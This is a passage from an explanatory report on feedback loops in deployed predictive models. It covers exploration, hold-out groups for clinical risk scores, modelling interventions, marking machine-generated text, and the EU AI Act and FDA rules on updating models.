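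All these methods correct for skewed exposure, provided the log has the true propensities and the policy gave every relevant action some chance of being chosen. A program can record its propensities exactly. If a doctor or an editor made the choice, analysts have to estimate the propensities from the recorded features, and the estimates will be wrong if the person acted on something unrecorded.

### Exploration

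To give every action a chance, the policy has to explore. Under a common rule, which Merkov and colleagues use in their simulations, the policy usually takes the action that looks best but, with a small probability ε, picks one of the A available actions at random. Every other action then has a propensity of ε/A. With ε = 0.1 and ten products, that is 1 percent, which is enough to improve each product's estimate quickly on a busy site. With 10,000 products it is one in 100,000, so a million visits would show each one at random only about ten times. Large platforms therefore learn little about individual items this way, unless they limit the random choice to a shortlist.

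Exploration loses something each time the random action is worse than the usual one, but what it reveals can improve many later decisions. Suppose the lender believes that 70 percent of self-employed applicants would repay. A repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 4, so the lender breaks even at 80 percent. If the belief is right, 20 trial loans lose 10 units on average. If 90 percent would repay, the trial loans earn 10 units on average, and 1,000 later loans earn another 500. Ignoring the risk that 20 loans give the wrong impression, the trial is worthwhile if the lender sees even a 2 percent chance that the true rate is 90 percent.

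The person harmed by exploration is often not the one who benefits. A shopper who sees a second-choice product loses almost nothing, but a borrower who defaults on a trial loan may end up with debts and a damaged credit record. A hospital can't choose treatments at random just to improve its software. The filter that corrects the policing model also depends on some exploration.

### Hold-out groups

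A health service that can't randomise care may be able to randomise access to the score. It chooses a random hold-out group of patients for whom it calculates no score, and doctors treat them as they would have before the score existed. The service then trains the next model only on data from this group. These patients can receive the same treatments as everyone else, so their outcomes show the risk under ordinary care rather than the risk without care.

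Chislett and colleagues describe the ethical objection to hold-out groups, whose patients are treated without a score. If a doctor has a duty to use the best available information for each patient, withholding a useful score violates that duty for the benefit of others. They answer that without a hold-out group, later scores become less accurate and everyone suffers. This answer is stronger for some diseases than for others. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, find hold-outs easier to accept for conditions such as tooth decay, where doctors and dentists often do well without a score. Chislett and colleagues doubt that even willing volunteers would justify a hold-out group where missing a case can be fatal.

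A health service can choose the group in three ways:

- It can draw patients at random. This gives the most representative data, but the patients have not agreed to take part.
- It can draw whole hospitals or districts at random. Doctors then use the same information for all their patients, but care depends on where people live, and the chosen areas may be unusual.
- It can ask for volunteers. This respects patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other people, so the new model may be less accurate for groups that seldom volunteer.

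British law doesn't necessarily require consent to train a model on health records. Chislett and colleagues argue that withholding a score, by contrast, may ethically require consent, which would undermine the random sample.

Drawing whole hospitals also helps keep the score from indirectly influencing the hold-out data. Doctors who see many scores may learn which patients tend to get high ones, and then treat hold-out patients accordingly. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning each doctor only to patients with scores or only to patients without them.

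They also work out how large the group should be. Let N be the total number of patients, n the number in the hold-out group, k₁ the average harm to a patient without a score, and k₂(n) the average harm to a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. The total harm is

k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n)

A larger group leaves more people without a score but gives the others a better one. Suppose a score from unlimited data would prevent 5 cases of a disease per 1,000 patients, and training on only n people adds 0.2/n cases per patient. For 100,000 patients, the avoidable cases are then about 0.005n + 20,000/n. This total is lowest at n = 2,000, where 10 cases come from withholding the score and 10 from its inaccuracy. It rises to 25 with 1,000 people in the group but only to about 22 with 3,000, so it is safer to make the group slightly too large than slightly too small. If the added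 cases shrink in proportion to 1/n, the best group size grows with the square root of the population, so a population four times as large needs a group only twice as large.

The paper's realistic example is ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. The researchers assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years. Their two methods for calculating the size of the hold-out group gave 10,271 and 13,313 out of about 400,000 pregnancies, or roughly 3 percent. The expected numbers of cases over the five years were 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size hardly matters. Without access to the original patient data, they used synthetic data to estimate how fast the score improves with more training cases, so another population might need a hold-out group of a rather different size.

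For large populations, the theory strongly favours hold-outs. If a health service uses them and updates the score more often as the population size N grows, total harm can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). With naive updating or no updating, it grows at least as fast as N. A population 1,000 times larger would have 100 times the harm with hold-outs and at least 1,000 times the harm without them. The proof assumes that risks keep drifting and that the benefit of a score depends directly on its accuracy. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that other methods may do better when a service records interventions in detail or when there is no drift.

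A service that has already scored everyone can't create a hold-out group retrospectively. Patients who had a score but no treatment can't substitute for one, because the score influenced who was treated. Scotland's SPARRA team had no hold-out group, so it proposed showing doctors the higher of the old and new scores. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore advise planning updates before the first deployment.

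### Modelling the intervention

If analysts know who received an intervention and how well it works, they can calculate what would have happened without it, so they don't have to withhold scores from anyone. But they can't estimate the intervention's effect from a log like the clinic's, in which care looked slightly harmful because doctors gave it only to frail patients.

But suppose a randomised trial has shown that care multiplies the risk of admission by 0.375. In the clinic's log, 22.5 percent of the treated patients went to hospital, and dividing by 0.375 gives them a risk of 60 percent without care. The untreated half have a risk of 20 percent, so the average risk without care is 40 percent, which is correct. The calculation is accurate only to the extent that the trial's result applies to these patients. If analysts used a factor of 0.5 from a trial in a different population, they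 would get 45 percent for the treated patients and an average of 32.5 percent.

Setting a treatment's effect in advance to its true value can make a risk model predict less well. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that ordinary risk models commonly estimate that blood-pressure drugs raise risk. The drugs actually lower it, but people who take them tend to have a higher risk to begin with, so drug use helps the model identify high-risk patients. Replacing the estimate with the true effect removes that information. The paper uses two models instead. The first predicts risk at the first visit, assuming that patients continue their current treatment. The second uses the causal effect to adjust the prediction whenever treatment changes.

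Another method that Fybish and Susnjak list is to add the deployed model's prediction to the next model's inputs, so that the next model can learn the prediction's effect. They note that this works only if that effect can be identified from the data. As with the two clips, this is difficult because a prediction computed from a patient's features never varies independently of them. Adding random noise to the prediction, as Wager and colleagues do, would supply the missing variation.

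A health service could also remove doctors' discretion. Liley and colleagues describe a scheme in which the service specifies exactly what doctors must do at each score, so analysts know every patient's features after the intervention. The scheme fails if doctors also respond to information the model doesn't receive. It may also turn the score into a regulated medical device, whereas many British scores are for information only.

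### Marking generated data

Marking machine-written text would give developers the intervention record missing from an unlabelled archive. If all 1,000 generated articles about the medicine were marked, developers could exclude them and recover the 20 percent rate at which people mention its side effect.

If half of the generated articles carry a mark, removing the marked ones corrects only a third of the error. It leaves 250 mentions in 1,500 articles, or 16.7 percent, compared with 15 percent in the whole archive. If 90 percent carry a mark, the figure rises to 19.1 percent. Marks can also disappear when people copy or rewrite a text, and older machine-written pages may never have had any.

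A mark shows where a text came from, but not whether it is accurate. Developers who discard everything with a mark will also lose generated text that experts have checked and corrected.

European law is beginning to require marks on generated content, mainly so that people know AI made it. The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm VdA, the EU has given AI providers an extension until 2 December 2026 to make their output recognisable. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* also mentions a voluntary code of practice on marking generated content.

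### What the law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence a system's later inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any such loops.

The article sets no test for whether a loop exists and doesn't specify which measures are appropriate. It also leaves unclear whether a model that analysts refit once a year counts as one that continues to learn. Its reference to biased outputs fits some loops better than others. A developer could argue that the radiotherapy model's outputs were not biased, because its predictions were accurate even though patients died for lack of treatment.

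Nobody has to comply with Article 15 of the EU AI Act yet, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the requirement. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 15. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a starting date of 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. VdA gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products.

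In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed regulating medical software over its whole life, so that manufacturers who monitored a model's performance could update it without a new approval each time. Liley and colleagues called this approach potentially seriously flawed because it could permit naive updating. Monitoring would only prompt the clinic's analysts to keep refitting their score, and the refitting is what made the score alternate.

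In 2021, European regulators treated each updated score as a new tool that needed its own evaluation. Testing each new version on a hold-out group would satisfy that requirement and supply clean data for the update. But repeated evaluations are expensive, and a developer can avoid them by leaving an ageing score in use.
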